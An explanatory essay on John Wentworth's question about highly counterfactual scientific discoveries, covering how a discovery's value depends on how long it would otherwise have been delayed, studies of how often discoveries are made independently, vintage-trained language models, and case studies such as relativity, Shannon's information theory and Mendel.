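# John Wentworth's "Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries?" and counterfactual research impact

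## What Wentworth asked, and why

Counterfactual impact is the difference a person's work made compared with what would have happened had they done something else. If a scientist had worked on another problem, someone else would usually have made the same discovery eventually, so the scientist's counterfactual impact is mostly how much sooner the world gained the knowledge.

On 23 April 2024 John Wentworth, who does research on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), posted *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries?* on LessWrong, a web forum popular with alignment researchers. The post begins from Wikipedia's long list of discoveries that several people made independently. The sociologist Robert Merton called these multiples, and called discoveries made by only one person or group singletons. Wentworth writes that multiples are the right cases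 for studying which parts of history would have happened regardless, but that researchers who want their own work to make a difference should look at discoveries "which nobody else was anywhere close to figuring out", because a discovery that someone else would have made shortly afterwards probably had little counterfactual impact. Nobody seemed to have compiled a list of those, so Wentworth asked readers for examples. A singleton does not necessarily qualify, since rivals may have dropped the problem once they saw it solved. The post does not mention alignment, but Wentworth and other authors have applied the idea to it elsewhere.

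Wentworth offered four tentative examples and invited readers to dispute them:

- Claude Shannon's information theory, the mathematics of how much data a channel can carry. The closest earlier work Wentworth knew of, notably Harry Nyquist's, was 20 years old.
- Einstein's special relativity. Henri Poincaré and Hendrik Lorentz had the equations two decades before, by Wentworth's recollection, without understanding what they meant.
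- Penicillin. Observers had noted the antibiotic effect of mould some 30 years earlier, and nobody had pursued it as a medicine.
- Louis Pasteur's work on the germ theory of disease, which came about two centuries after the microscope.

Each entry is based on a gap in years between when the prerequisites for a discovery were in place and when someone made it. The prerequisites are the data, instruments, mathematics and ideas without which nobody could have made the discovery.

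### Leading the parade

Wentworth had laid out the reasoning a few months earlier in *Leading The Parade*, an essay from early 2024. The title refers to a scene in the comedy *Animal House* in which a prankster steals the baton from the head of a marching band and leads the band down a dead-end alley. Wentworth guesses that a real band would be confused for a moment and then continue along the route, so the person in front would appear to lead without affecting where everyone goes. Wentworth asked for evidence from anyone who had tried this, and a commenter who heads a parade at a renaissance fair every year replied that it goes wherever the commenter takes it. The phrase is still useful for describing research in which someone is first to do something that others would soon have done.

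The essay is mainly an argument about status. Newton and Leibniz worked out calculus at around the same time, so mathematics would have lost little had either of them done something else, yet both are among the most famous mathematicians in history. Wentworth thinks this is normal, and that for most major discoveries there is strong evidence that someone else would soon have made them. Scientific fame goes to whoever was first, whether by a month or a generation. Business reputations reflect counterfactual impact somewhat better. Plenty of people built home computers in the 1980s, and Apple's founders became famous for building better ones, so their standing depended on how far their product was ahead of the next best. The exception is a natural monopoly, where a firm that arrives slightly ahead of its rivals can keep the whole market. Copying the habits of famous laboratories may therefore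 teach a researcher only how to be first. Wentworth would be interested in a management technique from Bell Labs, where Shannon worked, only if it had helped to produce Shannon's theory.

How far this holds depends on whether most famous discoveries were close to happening anyway, which Wentworth offers as an impression. The essay doesn't count such discoveries, and Wentworth had never seen a systematic study of the question.

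Several commenters accepted the history but objected to its implications for credit. If Newton and Leibniz each get credit only for what would have been missing without them, each gets almost nothing for calculus. One commenter proposed the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a person's added contribution over every order in which the participants could have joined. If either of two people would have sufficed, the first to join adds everything and the second adds nothing, so each receives half the credit. Another commenter wanted to reward the attempt, because someone may look hard for a neglected problem, solve it, and then learn of a rival whom nobody could have known about. That bad luck is weak evidence about whether they chose well. These are good points about how to treat scientists, but Wentworth wanted to learn from history what makes a large difference, and that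 requires setting aside near-simultaneous discoveries, however much the discoverers deserve their fame.

Because near-ties are a matter of degree, Wentworth replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a discovery was counterfactual with an estimate of the delay, the number of years later it would otherwise have come. Wentworth suspects that the largest delays in history may be modest. If ten years is near the top of what anyone has achieved, then the ten-year cases deserve close study, even though ten years does not sound like much. The essay ends its main argument by proposing that someone take a big list of discoveries, estimate whether each delay would have run to months, years or decades, and sort the list by delay. Wentworth had tried giving the job to GPT-4, but it rated basically every discovery as not very counterfactual and produced much the same generic argument each time. The April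 2024 question asked people for the discoveries with the longest delays.

Richard Ngo had made a similar request on 16 May 2019, in *Which scientific discovery was most ahead of its time?*, asking which advances would have come much later without their particular discoverers. Ngo had been struck by how continuous the history of science looked, with most breakthroughs building on ideas already in circulation. Ngo also wanted answers to allow for the pace of the period, because a decade gained in the twentieth century seemed about as impressive as half a century gained in ancient Greece. *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery*, a 1972 *Scientific American* article by a molecular geneticist, had earlier discussed what it means to call a discovery "ahead of its time".

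One reader of Wentworth's 2024 question found the word "counterfactual" jarring, because it usually describes something that could have happened but did not, whereas Shannon's theory did happen. The reader supposed that Wentworth meant "surprising", and nominated discoveries that went against the prevailing views of their time, including Galileo's principle of relativity and Bell's theorem in quantum mechanics. Another participant replied that the word was short for a narrower idea, a discovery that would not have happened another way for a long time if it had not happened when it did. The difference affects which discoveries belong on the list, because a result can astonish a whole field and still be only months away if a new instrument is about to reveal it. The participants wanted a clearer term, and someone suggested "counterfactually robust", but "long delay" is plainer, since "counterfactually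 robust" could equally describe a discovery that was bound to happen.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose a discovery brings a benefit of *b* a year from the day people start to use it. In the actual world the benefit begins at once. In a world where the discoverer did something else, it begins *D* years later, *D* being the delay. After that date both worlds receive the same *b* every year, so the entire difference between them lies in the first *D* years:

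**value of a discovery = yearly benefit × delay, or V = b × D**

Suppose, in one invented case, that a result is worth $1 billion a year and a rival would have published it six months later. The person who found it first added $500 million in value. In a second invented case, a result is worth $50 million a year, but nobody else would have found it for 40 years, so its discoverer added $2 billion. The second result was the better one to work on, even though the first is more important knowledge.

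The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the principle a decade before Wentworth's posts, in chapter 15 of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the risks of AI that surpasses human abilities. *Superintelligence 29*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises the principle as saying that a discovery makes information available earlier. The discovery's value is therefore the value of having the information sooner, which can be far smaller than the value of the information itself. Bostrom repeats a colleague's barb that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner could have accomplished something important but didn't.

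Bostrom compares the time gained with what the same mind could have produced on another problem, and that comparison is part of the definition of counterfactual impact. The $2 billion in the example is a gross figure, so one should subtract whatever the discoverer would otherwise have achieved. There is also an upward adjustment because, according to the reading-group guide, solving a problem frees whoever would have solved it later to do something else. That may be something a third person would have done, who is then freed in turn, and nobody can trace this chain very far.

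The formula also assumes that people use the discovery. The yearly benefit is zero until there is uptake, meaning that other people learn of the discovery and build on it, however far ahead of its time the discoverer was. No one can observe *D*, because history ran only once. We can instead consider the annual chance of rediscovery, *h*, which is the probability that someone else makes the discovery in a given year if no one else has made it before then. When *h* is high, the likely delay is short.

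The formula assumes that the rival would eventually have found the same thing, and it misleads when that is false. A commenter on the parade essay observed that technologies often compete as substitutes, as different engine designs do, and that the first design to arrive gathers experience that then makes it the better choice. If someone else had been first with a lead-free fuel additive, the commenter suggested, the world might have avoided a lot of brain damage. Being a few months ahead could then determine which technology everyone uses for decades, and an estimate based on the short delay would miss most of the impact. Someone replied by asking for historical examples of people who had done this successfully and on purpose. Nobody in the thread gave any, so the possibility is real but hard to plan around.

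### The case for small delays

Two answers to Wentworth's question challenged the premise that a discovery has little impact if someone else was close behind. The more precise one, in the 2024 thread, uses a toy model in which each year brings one important discovery, worth $1 billion a year, and a million unimportant ones. Each important discovery is a prerequisite for the next. If someone makes 2025's important discovery in 2024, the one due in 2026 arrives in 2025, and every later one also arrives a year early.

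| Year | Discoveries in use without the speed-up | Discoveries in use with it | Extra benefit that year | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0 | 1 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 2025 | 1 | 2 | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| 2026 | 2 | 3 | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| 2033 | 9 | 10 | $1 billion | $10 billion |

The count starts with the discovery due in 2025. The world is always one discovery ahead of where it would have been, and gains an extra $1 billion every year for as long as the model holds. If the discovery had led to nothing else, making it a year early would have brought $1 billion only once. Over 30 years, the sequence makes the same one-year lead worth 30 times as much.

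The model tends to overstate the gain from making a discovery sooner, because an earlier discovery brings the next one forward only if the next one was waiting for it. If the discovery due in 2026 also needs a telescope that nobody will finish before 2026, the gain stops there. Bostrom had similarly argued that getting a theoretical result slightly sooner has great value only if the further work it makes possible is itself important and urgent.

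The other answer considers all discoverers together. Its writer suggests that without whoever was historically first, each important discovery would have arrived perhaps a couple of years late, leaving the world permanently several years behind and plausibly 5 to 10% poorer for centuries. The figure is a guess, though a sensible one, since an economy that grows by 2.5% a year would be about that much poorer if it ran two to four years behind. But the estimate is for all first discoverers combined. A person choosing a research problem controls one discovery, and the loss from removing that person alone could be anything from nothing to a large part of the total.

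The sequence argument weakens Wentworth's claim as worded, because a one-year lead can be worth a great deal, but longer leads are still worth more. Suppose that in the same toy model nobody else would have made the 2024 discovery until 2034. Without it, the sequence stops for ten years, the gap between the two worlds grows to ten discoveries, and the extra benefit from then on is $10 billion a year. Over 30 years the total is $255 billion, against $30 billion for the one-year lead. Ngo's allowance for the pace of science also applies here, since a one-year delay in a fast-moving period holds up more discoveries.

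The argument does rule out ranking discoveries by delay alone. A ten-year lead on a result worth $1 billion a year, with no other work depending on it, brings $10 billion, while the one-year lead at the head of the line brings $30 billion over three decades. A researcher who takes Wentworth's advice therefore has to ask what other work depends on solving a problem, as well as who else is likely to solve it.

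## How to estimate how long a discovery would have been delayed

Filling in the table of delays that Wentworth proposed in *Leading The Parade* requires evidence on whether anyone else was close to making each discovery. GPT-4 was little help in judging this because it gave nearly the same verdict every time, although its estimates of the delays did vary, and it was good at suggesting earlier or simultaneous discoveries for Wentworth to check. A commenter on *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries?* asked Claude and Gemini for candidates, then had to strike out many that they already knew had several discoverers, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR.

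Someone filling in the table by hand could follow six steps for each discovery. Wentworth suggested three of them: dating the prerequisites, looking for rivals and estimating the delay. The other three deal with problems that other people ran into when they tried to judge real cases.

1. Date the prerequisites. List them and find the year in which the last one became available. Check for new demand too, since people may ignore a workable idea until they have a use for it. If a discovery came within months of a new instrument, it was probably within reach of anyone who had the instrument.
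2. Look for other people who made the discovery or nearly did. Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, an article for the newsletter *Construction Physics*, counts three kinds of rival. Some only described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, as Julius Lilienfeld did in a 1926 patent for a transistor that the materials of the day almost certainly ruled out. Some made a serious attempt along the right lines and failed, as Wilhelm Ostwald did with ammonia. Others succeeded or came close, like Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle, who independently invented the jet engine in the 1930s.
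3. Check that the rivals worked independently. Nicolas Appert and Peter Durand both appear in histories of preserved food, but Durand apparently just patented Appert's process in England. Without Appert there might have been no Durand. The records often don't settle the matter, and Potter generally trusted historians who called two efforts independent.
4. Look for discoveries that people lost and later made again. Rivals usually drop a problem that they see solved, so nobody learns how long they would have taken. If the field overlooks the result, as biologists overlooked Gregor Mendel's, the search goes on and the date of the rediscovery measures the delay directly.
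5. Check uptake. Lilienfeld's patent shows that someone other than the Bell Labs team could have the idea of a transistor. It did not give anyone a transistor, and it came to light only when Bell Labs went to file its own patent in 1948.
6. Estimate the delay to the nearest order of magnitude. The evidence rarely supports anything finer.

### Calculus as a worked case

Newton and Leibniz are Wentworth's standard example of a short delay. The two men worked from much the same material. According to MathPages, a site of essays on mathematics, Leibniz bought a book in London by Isaac Barrow, Newton's teacher, which contained most of the basic rules of differentiation and integration in geometrical form. Leibniz also kept receiving reports of English mathematics for several years. According to Justin Math's *History of Calculus*, most modern historians think Leibniz probably saw some of Newton's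 early manuscripts but had already reached his own conclusions. The two inventions therefore pass the test of independence, despite the shared prerequisites.

Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, but Leibniz's version was the first to reach large numbers of people. Newton developed his methods first and did not publish them. Leibniz published his in 1682 and 1684, and *"Our" Notation from Their Quarrel*, a history of the dispute as it appears in textbooks, describes how the brothers Jakob and Johann Bernoulli extended them and how Johann took them to Paris in 1692. Mathematicians on the continent would therefore have lost little time if Newton had done something else. If Leibniz had, they would have had to wait for Newton to publish, and nobody knows how long he would have taken without a rival in print.

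Wentworth goes further and argues that since two people found calculus at about the same time, it would be surprising if nobody else was close to finding it. A commenter on *Leading The Parade* doubts this, because perhaps no more than five people alive at the time could have found it, and only two did, rather than tens or hundreds. Another commenter points out that ideas then took months or years to travel, so the third person was probably at least that far behind.

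Suppose there were five such people, each with a 40% chance of finding calculus within a given 20 years, so that we would expect two to succeed. Without Newton and Leibniz, the chance that at least one of the other three succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. But the two who succeeded were probably the most likely of the five to do so. If each of the others had only a 10% chance, the figure drops to 27%, and the discovery would probably have taken more than 20 years. Two simultaneous discoverers are therefore good evidence about what would have happened without one of them, but much poorer evidence about what would have happened without both. A researcher choosing a problem needs only the first kind of evidence, because any rivals will carry on whatever the researcher decides.

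### How often discoveries have a second discoverer

Calculus is one case, and historians have been collecting others for a century. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 multiples in 1922. Robert Merton had collected 261 by 1961, and observed that scholars had been rediscovering the phenomenon since the early nineteenth century. Matt Clancy points out in his research review, *How common is independent discovery?*, that such lists prove only that multiples happen. Estimating how often they happen also requires counting the discoveries that nobody duplicated.

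Clancy reviews several studies that do this. In spring 1966, Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Of these, 63% said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, and 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If the average respondent was halfway through a project, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. Hill and Stein studied structural biology, where researchers who work out a protein's shape deposit it in a database that usually keeps it confidential until publication. They could therefore use the database to see when two teams were working on the same protein, which happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017.

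US patents give a far lower figure. Until 2013 the patent office awarded a patent to whoever had invented something first, and held a proceeding when two groups claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 such cases between 1998 and 2014. Clancy calculates that even if every case was a true multiple, they would amount to about 0.02% of the applications that led to patents over a comparable period.

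Potter finds a rate many times higher than any of these. Potter looked for rivals to each of the roughly 190 inventions dated from 1800 to 1970 in Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. Of these, 105 (55%) involved some kind of multiple effort, and 72 (38%) had multiple successes or near-successes. The overall rate changed little over the period, and the differences between electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions were no larger than chance might explain.

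Much of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. Most papers and patents are minor, while Potter's list contains only inventions that changed history. Important problems also attract more people. Hill and Stein showed this by predicting how many citations each protein structure would earn, using only facts available before the research began. More teams worked on the more promising proteins, and the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Potter also counts descriptions and failed attempts, however many years apart they were. British inventors made more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831. A patent proceeding, by contrast, includes only rivals who finished and filed at nearly the same time.

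Clancy and Potter disagree about which discoveries are at risk of being missed. Clancy expects plenty of redundancy when people can see in advance that a result will matter, but very little for ideas whose importance becomes clear only in retrospect. Few people look for those, so if one researcher gives up, nobody else may try for a very long time. Potter answers that multiples were common among the 190 inventions even though the list includes both kinds. Miners obviously needed a safety lamp, for example, while the importance of electrical induction became clear only later. Potter considers this weak evidence until someone divides the list into the two groups and compares them, which would be hard.

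It is also weak for two other reasons. Eighty-five of the inventions had no rival of any kind, and these may include many of the ideas that nobody recognised. An idea that everyone missed also won't appear on a list of historic inventions. The protein data support Clancy's view, because the number of competing teams rose with how important scientists could have expected the work to be.

Wars and closed borders make it possible to study longer delays, because researchers who are cut off from each other keep looking for things that the other side has already found. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and citations of the other side's papers fell by 85%. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose work Clancy also reviews, compared the titles of papers and found that the two sides' research grew less alike with every year of the war, though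 some of that may reflect different wartime needs. The Cold War lasted longer. When it ended, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. He learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Yet the total output of mathematics papers and the citations to them changed little after the border opened. Perhaps both sides had already found the most important results, or those results had crossed the border anyway.

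### From an annual chance to a delay

To turn these rates into delays, start with the annual chance of rediscovery, *h*, and assume for the moment that it stays the same every year. The chance that nobody makes the discovery in a given year is 1 − *h*, so the chance that nobody makes it in *n* years is:

**chance of no discovery in n years = (1 − h)ⁿ**

Clancy applies this to the 2 to 3% found in the studies of papers, treating it as a yearly risk. At 2%, there is a 67% chance that 20 years pass without anyone else making the discovery. At 3%, the chance is 54%. If a typical project takes two years rather than one, the yearly risk is about half as large, and these chances rise to about 82% and 74%. For important work, Clancy tries an illustrative rate of 10% a year, which lowers the chance to 12%. Half of all discoveries with an *h* of 2% would be made by someone else within about 34 years,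 and half of those with an *h* of 10% within about seven.

Potter's figures are not enough to calculate *h* for major inventions, because *h* also depends on how far apart in time the rivals were. A 38% chance of a rival success gives an *h* of about 9% if it covers five years, but only 2.4% if it covers 20 years.

We can also use the same formula to estimate *h* from a gap in the record, a period of years when all the prerequisites for a discovery were in place but nobody made it. The table gives the chance of such a gap in an easy case and a hard one.

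| Years without the discovery | Chance if *h* = 2% | Chance if *h* = 10% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 90% | 59% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 82% | 35% | 2.3 |
| 20 | 67% | 12% | 5.5 |

Someone who began by thinking the two cases equally likely should give the lower *h* a probability of only 52% after one empty year, but 85% after 20. The result also depends on the starting probability. If only one important discovery in ten has an *h* as low as 2%, 20 empty years raise the probability from 10% to just 38%.

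The calculus commenter also argued that only Darwin and Wallace were close to discovering natural selection, partly because nobody else published on it in the 18 months between their joint announcement and *On the Origin of Species*. By this arithmetic, a gap that short is very little evidence. It is even weaker evidence because the announcement was already in print, so anyone else working on the idea had lost the chance to be first.

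Long gaps can mislead too. Suppose *h* is 1% for 18 years and then jumps to 25% because the field has matured. A 20-year gap would occur 47% of the time, yet the discoverer at the end of it would be only about four years ahead of the next person on average. Dating the last prerequisite carefully deals with this if the change came from a new telescope, but the dating is much harder if the change came from a gradual build-up of neighbouring results. *h* may also fall, as Clancy notes, when researchers move on.

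Choosing examples for their long gaps is also a problem, because some long gaps occur by chance. Imagine 1,000 important problems, each with an *h* of 10%. About 120 of them will go unsolved for 20 years by luck alone. Anyone who collects striking gaps will collect those 120, although for each of them the next discoverer was still only about ten years away on average. Wentworth's table would avoid this bias if its compiler chose the discoveries before looking at the gaps, but a thread that collects readers' best examples can't avoid it.

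### Models trained only on old text

A language model trained only on text from before a discovery might come closer to rerunning history. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training one on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In a proposed formal version, the Einstein Test, experts would assemble the knowledge of the period and exclude anything later. They would also supply the results of any experiment the system requested, provided scientists of the time could have carried it out.

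Philip Ball described the first attempts in a 2026 report for *Nature*. Zhang Jiaxin (2026) summarized that report for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, which describes mostly failures. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called GPT-1900 on text from before 1900 and prompted it with observations that physicists of the period could have made. When prompted about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once produced the idea that light breaks up into a great many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. It did not develop this further, and most of its answers imitated the language of old physics without getting the relationships right. Hla also gave it the thought experiment about a lift that had led Einstein towards general relativity. A success with that prompt would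 have counted for less, because the thought experiment was part of the discovery.

A related model, *GPT-1905*, was trained on text from up to just before special relativity, including Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron. Comparing such models could one day help to date a discovery's prerequisites. If the 1905 model could reach a result that the 1900 model could not, the missing prerequisite was probably in text written between those years.

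Talkie-1930 was the largest such model that its developers knew of in April 2026. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They want to see whether models of this kind can come up with later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent. So far they have tested whether a model trained without any computer programs can write one after seeing a few examples. All its correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. The most interesting one turned a routine for encoding a message into one for decoding it by changing a plus to a minus.

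Keeping later knowledge out of a model is difficult. Talkie identified Franklin Roosevelt as the president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws, and Zhang reports that it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, a 1925 book may carry a preface from 1960, and library catalogues sometimes give the wrong date. The developers also used a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge Talkie's answers during training, which introduced some modern influence. Researchers would need to check for leaked knowledge before crediting the model with a discovery.

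If a success survived that search, it would prove that the prerequisites were sufficient, but not that someone would soon have used them. Someone would also have had to decide that the problem was worth working on, and in the test, the tester makes that decision by asking the question.

A failure is much harder to interpret, because the model may be too weak. The text available to train it is scarce and badly scanned. The Talkie team found that training on standard machine transcriptions worked only 30% as well as training on human ones, though simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models can derive consequences from premises but have no way to invent the premises, so they would fail to discover general relativity however close it was to being discovered. That may be too strong. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of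 Paul Erdős's, and Zhang quotes the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan calling the proof a real conceptual advance, though one built from ideas already in the literature. But Mullainathan and colleagues had also given a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, and it came up with a different wrong law for each. That failure was due entirely to the model, because the data contained the correct law.

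Testers could learn more from a model's failures by first testing it on known multiples. Potter lists the electron microscope as invented independently by a team in Berlin and by Reinhold Rüdenberg in 1931 and 1932, just after Talkie's text ends. If a model cannot invent it from that text, its failure to reach some other invention is no evidence that the other invention was far ahead of its time. Once models can regularly reproduce the multiples, the discoveries they still miss will be worth examining for long delays.

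## The nominated discoveries and how well they hold up

Readers sent Wentworth several dozen nominations, mostly from memory. Relativity is the best one to test in detail, because historians can follow the work of Einstein and his rivals almost day by day. It includes two theories, special and general relativity, which differ greatly in how counterfactual they were.

### Special relativity

Special relativity describes how measurements of time and distance differ between observers who move steadily relative to each other. Lorentz published its equations in nearly final form in 1904, and Poincaré corrected them in June 1905, a few weeks before Einstein submitted his paper. This history contradicts both parts of Wentworth's case for it as a counterfactual discovery, which were that the equations were 20 years old when Einstein explained them in 1905 and that nobody had got closer in between.

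One of the equations converts the time *t* of an event for one observer into the time *t′* for another, who moves at speed *v*:

**t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)**

Here *x* is the event's position and *c* is the speed of light. Lorentz treated *t′* as a mathematical aid and *t* as the true time, measured at rest in the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light. Einstein treated both times as equally real and dropped the ether. Wentworth had Einstein's interpretation in mind, but Poincaré had already reached part of it. In 1900 he explained an earlier version of *t′* as the time moving observers would read on their clocks if they set them by exchanging light signals and ignored their own motion.

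Einstein wrote in 1955 that, looking back, special relativity was ripe for discovery in 1905. That could be modesty, but it fits the dates. *If Not Darwin, Who?*, a *Nautilus* article that looks for substitutes for famous scientists, considers Lorentz but prefers James Clerk Maxwell, whose equations for electricity and magnetism had created the problem. Maxwell died in 1879, so choosing him doesn't help estimate how much later special relativity would have come without Einstein. Lorentz and Poincaré were alive and working on the problem. Someone would probably have dropped the ether within a few years, and meanwhile physicists would have had equations that gave the same predictions.

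### General relativity

General relativity extends special relativity to gravity, which it explains as the curvature of space and time around matter. One reader called it a much better example than special relativity, because the only people who came close, Gunnar Nordström and David Hilbert, were building on Einstein's unfinished work. The commenter who asked Claude and Gemini for candidates had rejected it as a known multiple, so the two disagree about whether Einstein's rivals worked independently of him.

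The case that general relativity was a multiple discovery rests on Hilbert, the leading mathematician at Göttingen, having presented his theory on 20 November 1915, five days before Einstein presented his final equations in Berlin. Renn and Stachel (2007), in *Hilbert's Foundation of Physics*, call it a legend that Hilbert needed only half a year for what took Einstein eight years. Sauer (1998), in *The Relativity of Discovery*, traces how much of Einstein's work was available to Hilbert. The Göttingen mathematicians heard a report on Einstein's draft theory in December 1913. Einstein gave six lectures there in the summer of 1915, and in November he sent Hilbert the proofs of his latest paper.

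Who reached the final equations first is a separate dispute. In modern notation, Einstein's last step added one term:

**11 November: Rμν = κTμν**

**25 November: Rμν − ½gμνR = κTμν**

The left side describes curvature, the right side matter and energy, and κ is a constant. The first version worked only if Einstein made a special assumption about matter. Corry, Renn and Stachel (1997), in *Belated decision in the Hilbert-Einstein priority dispute*, examined the printer's proofs of Hilbert's paper and found no explicit field equations in them. The proofs are dated 6 December and Einstein's paper came out on 2 December, so Hilbert could have added the equations after reading it. Winterberg, in *On The Hilbert-Einstein Priority Dispute*, objects that the proofs are worthless as evidence because someone had cut away part of a sheet. Sauer thinks the missing piece probably held the function from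 which the equations follow, and that Hilbert may have cut it out to avoid copying it by hand. Hilbert may therefore have had the equations in implicit form. According to *From the Berlin "Entwurf" Field Equations to the Einstein Tensor II* (2012), he also acknowledged Einstein's priority in handwriting on the proofs.

Neither answer would make general relativity a true multiple. If Einstein had died in October 1915, Hilbert would probably have finished the theory within months. But if Einstein had taken up a different problem in 1907, Hilbert would have had no draft theory or lectures to learn from. A researcher choosing a problem is in the same position as Einstein in 1907, so the reader who preferred general relativity was right.

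Nordström was not independent of Einstein either. *The Einstein-Nordström Theory* (2012) recounts that he devised his 1912 theory as an alternative to Einstein's idea that gravity changes the speed of light. Weinstein (2014), in *Did Einstein "Nostrify" Hilbert's Final Form of the Field Equations*, adds that Nordström later relied on Einstein's corrections, though Einstein also drew inspiration from him. Nordström was also pursuing a different kind of theory, a scalar theory, which describes gravity with a single number at each point in space and time, whereas general relativity needs ten. Einstein had ruled out scalar theories early on, and Giulini (2008), in *What is (not) wrong with scalar gravity?*, notes that this set him against most of his colleagues in the search, including Nordström, Max Abraham, Gustav Mie and Max von Laue. Giulini also finds that Einstein's reasons were mistaken.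 Scalar gravity was a workable theory, refuted only by later observations. Einstein's lead was therefore partly luck, since Pitts (2015), in *Space-time Philosophy Reconstructed via Massive Nordström Scalar Gravities?*, concludes that without the mistake there would have been much less reason to try anything more complicated so early.

Pitts quotes an estimate by the physicist Hans Ohanian that others would have found general relativity about 20 years later, by way of quantum mechanics. Pitts can imagine it taking 30. One rough check is that in 1939, 24 years after Einstein's 1915 theory, Wolfgang Pauli and Markus Fierz arrived at the form its equations take for weak gravity while working out the possible types of quantum field, although they already knew the theory. Mercury's orbit might have led physicists to general relativity sooner, because it departs slightly from Newton's predictions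 and Nordström's theory did not account for the difference, but they could have blamed unseen matter.

A delay of 20 or 30 years is very long by Wentworth's standards. The value of having the theory that much earlier depends on what people did with it in that time, which was mostly astronomy and cosmology. The best-known practical use is in GPS, which has to correct its clocks for relativity. Work on GPS began in the 1970s, and on either estimate physicists would have had the theory by then anyway.

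### Information theory and the transistor

Wentworth's favourite example is the information theory that Shannon published in 1948. Engineers had assumed that different kinds of signal needed different kinds of equipment. Shannon proved that one number describes how much information any source produces, and another describes how much any channel can carry. The first number, the entropy, is measured in bits:

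**H = −Σ p log₂ p**

The sum runs over the possible messages, each with probability *p*. A fair coin produces one bit per toss, while a coin that lands heads 90% of the time produces only 0.47. As long as a source produces less than the channel's capacity, some code can transmit its output with as few errors as one likes. A wire that flips one pulse in ten at random has a capacity of 0.53 bits per pulse. About 900 pulses are therefore enough to transmit 1,000 tosses of the biased coin almost perfectly, even though around 90 of the pulses arrive flipped.

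The closest earlier work was by Nyquist and by Ralph Hartley, whose *Transmission of Information* appeared in 1928. Wentworth contrasts the 20-year gap that followed with the transistor, which came out of the same laboratory at almost the same time. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain had a working transistor in December 1947. They had worried that researchers at Purdue University would build one first, and their colleague William Shockley produced a different design within months. Laws (2013) reports in *Who Invented the Transistor?* that Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker independently built a very similar device in Paris early in 1948, before Bell Labs had announced its own.

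Shannon also had rivals, who were closer to his results than Wentworth realised. In his paper, Shannon credited Norbert Wiener, William Tuller and H. Sullivan with independently developing similar formulas for the capacity of a channel with one common kind of noise, though they interpreted the formulas somewhat differently. None of the three is known to have had the general theorems.

In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter objected that hardly anyone had needed information theory before Shannon. Telegraph operators could correct a garbled word from its context, but one wrong letter in an encrypted message could turn the whole text into nonsense. Shannon worked on cryptography during the war, and the commenter guessed that he was among the first hundred people to face the problem. If so, we should count only the years from about 1940, and a gap of eight years is weak evidence of a long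 delay. Wentworth replied that thousands of people had worked on cryptography, and that correcting errors was only an application of the theory. He said the central idea was that any channel can carry any kind of information efficiently, and that nobody was looking for it because nobody saw a problem there.

The reply is convincing about the theory but less so about its early uses. Wentworth's main evidence of practical impact is the first efficient error-correcting code, which Richard Hamming published in 1950 after sharing an office with Shannon. Hamming's code protects four bits by sending seven. Another commenter pointed out that a crude scheme, sending everything twice with a check bit on each copy, needs ten. Hamming's code therefore saves 30%, which matters little while the price of electronics is halving every few years.

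The best guide to how long information theory would have been delayed without Shannon comes from a reader who writes histories of research. The reader thought Shannon may not have been far ahead with the first results, but that he opened the field and largely completed it by himself, which normally takes five to ten people between five and 20 years.

### Early discoveries that nobody used

Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, after counting how traits passed down through generations of peas. Biologists took almost no notice until 1900, when several botanists arrived at the same laws. He was therefore 34 years ahead, and the dates are as reliable as such evidence gets. But his discovery had almost no benefit in any of those years, and by the time people wanted the laws, they had found them again. Readers who first nominated Mendel conceded that his impact was low.

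This problem arises whenever lost discoveries are used to measure delays. Years of neglect show that the discoverer was ahead of others, but they also mean that nobody benefited from the discovery during that time.

Barbara McClintock's work on maize had a similar fate. In the 1940s she found that some genetic elements move around within the chromosomes and switch other genes off and on. Geneticists were mapping genes to fixed positions, and most of them dismissed the idea until molecular biologists confirmed it in the 1960s and 1970s. She was about 20 years ahead, but other researchers made little use of her discovery for most of that time. She could keep going because the Carnegie Institution gave her a permanent post at Cold Spring Harbor, with no teaching and no need to win grants from sceptical colleagues.

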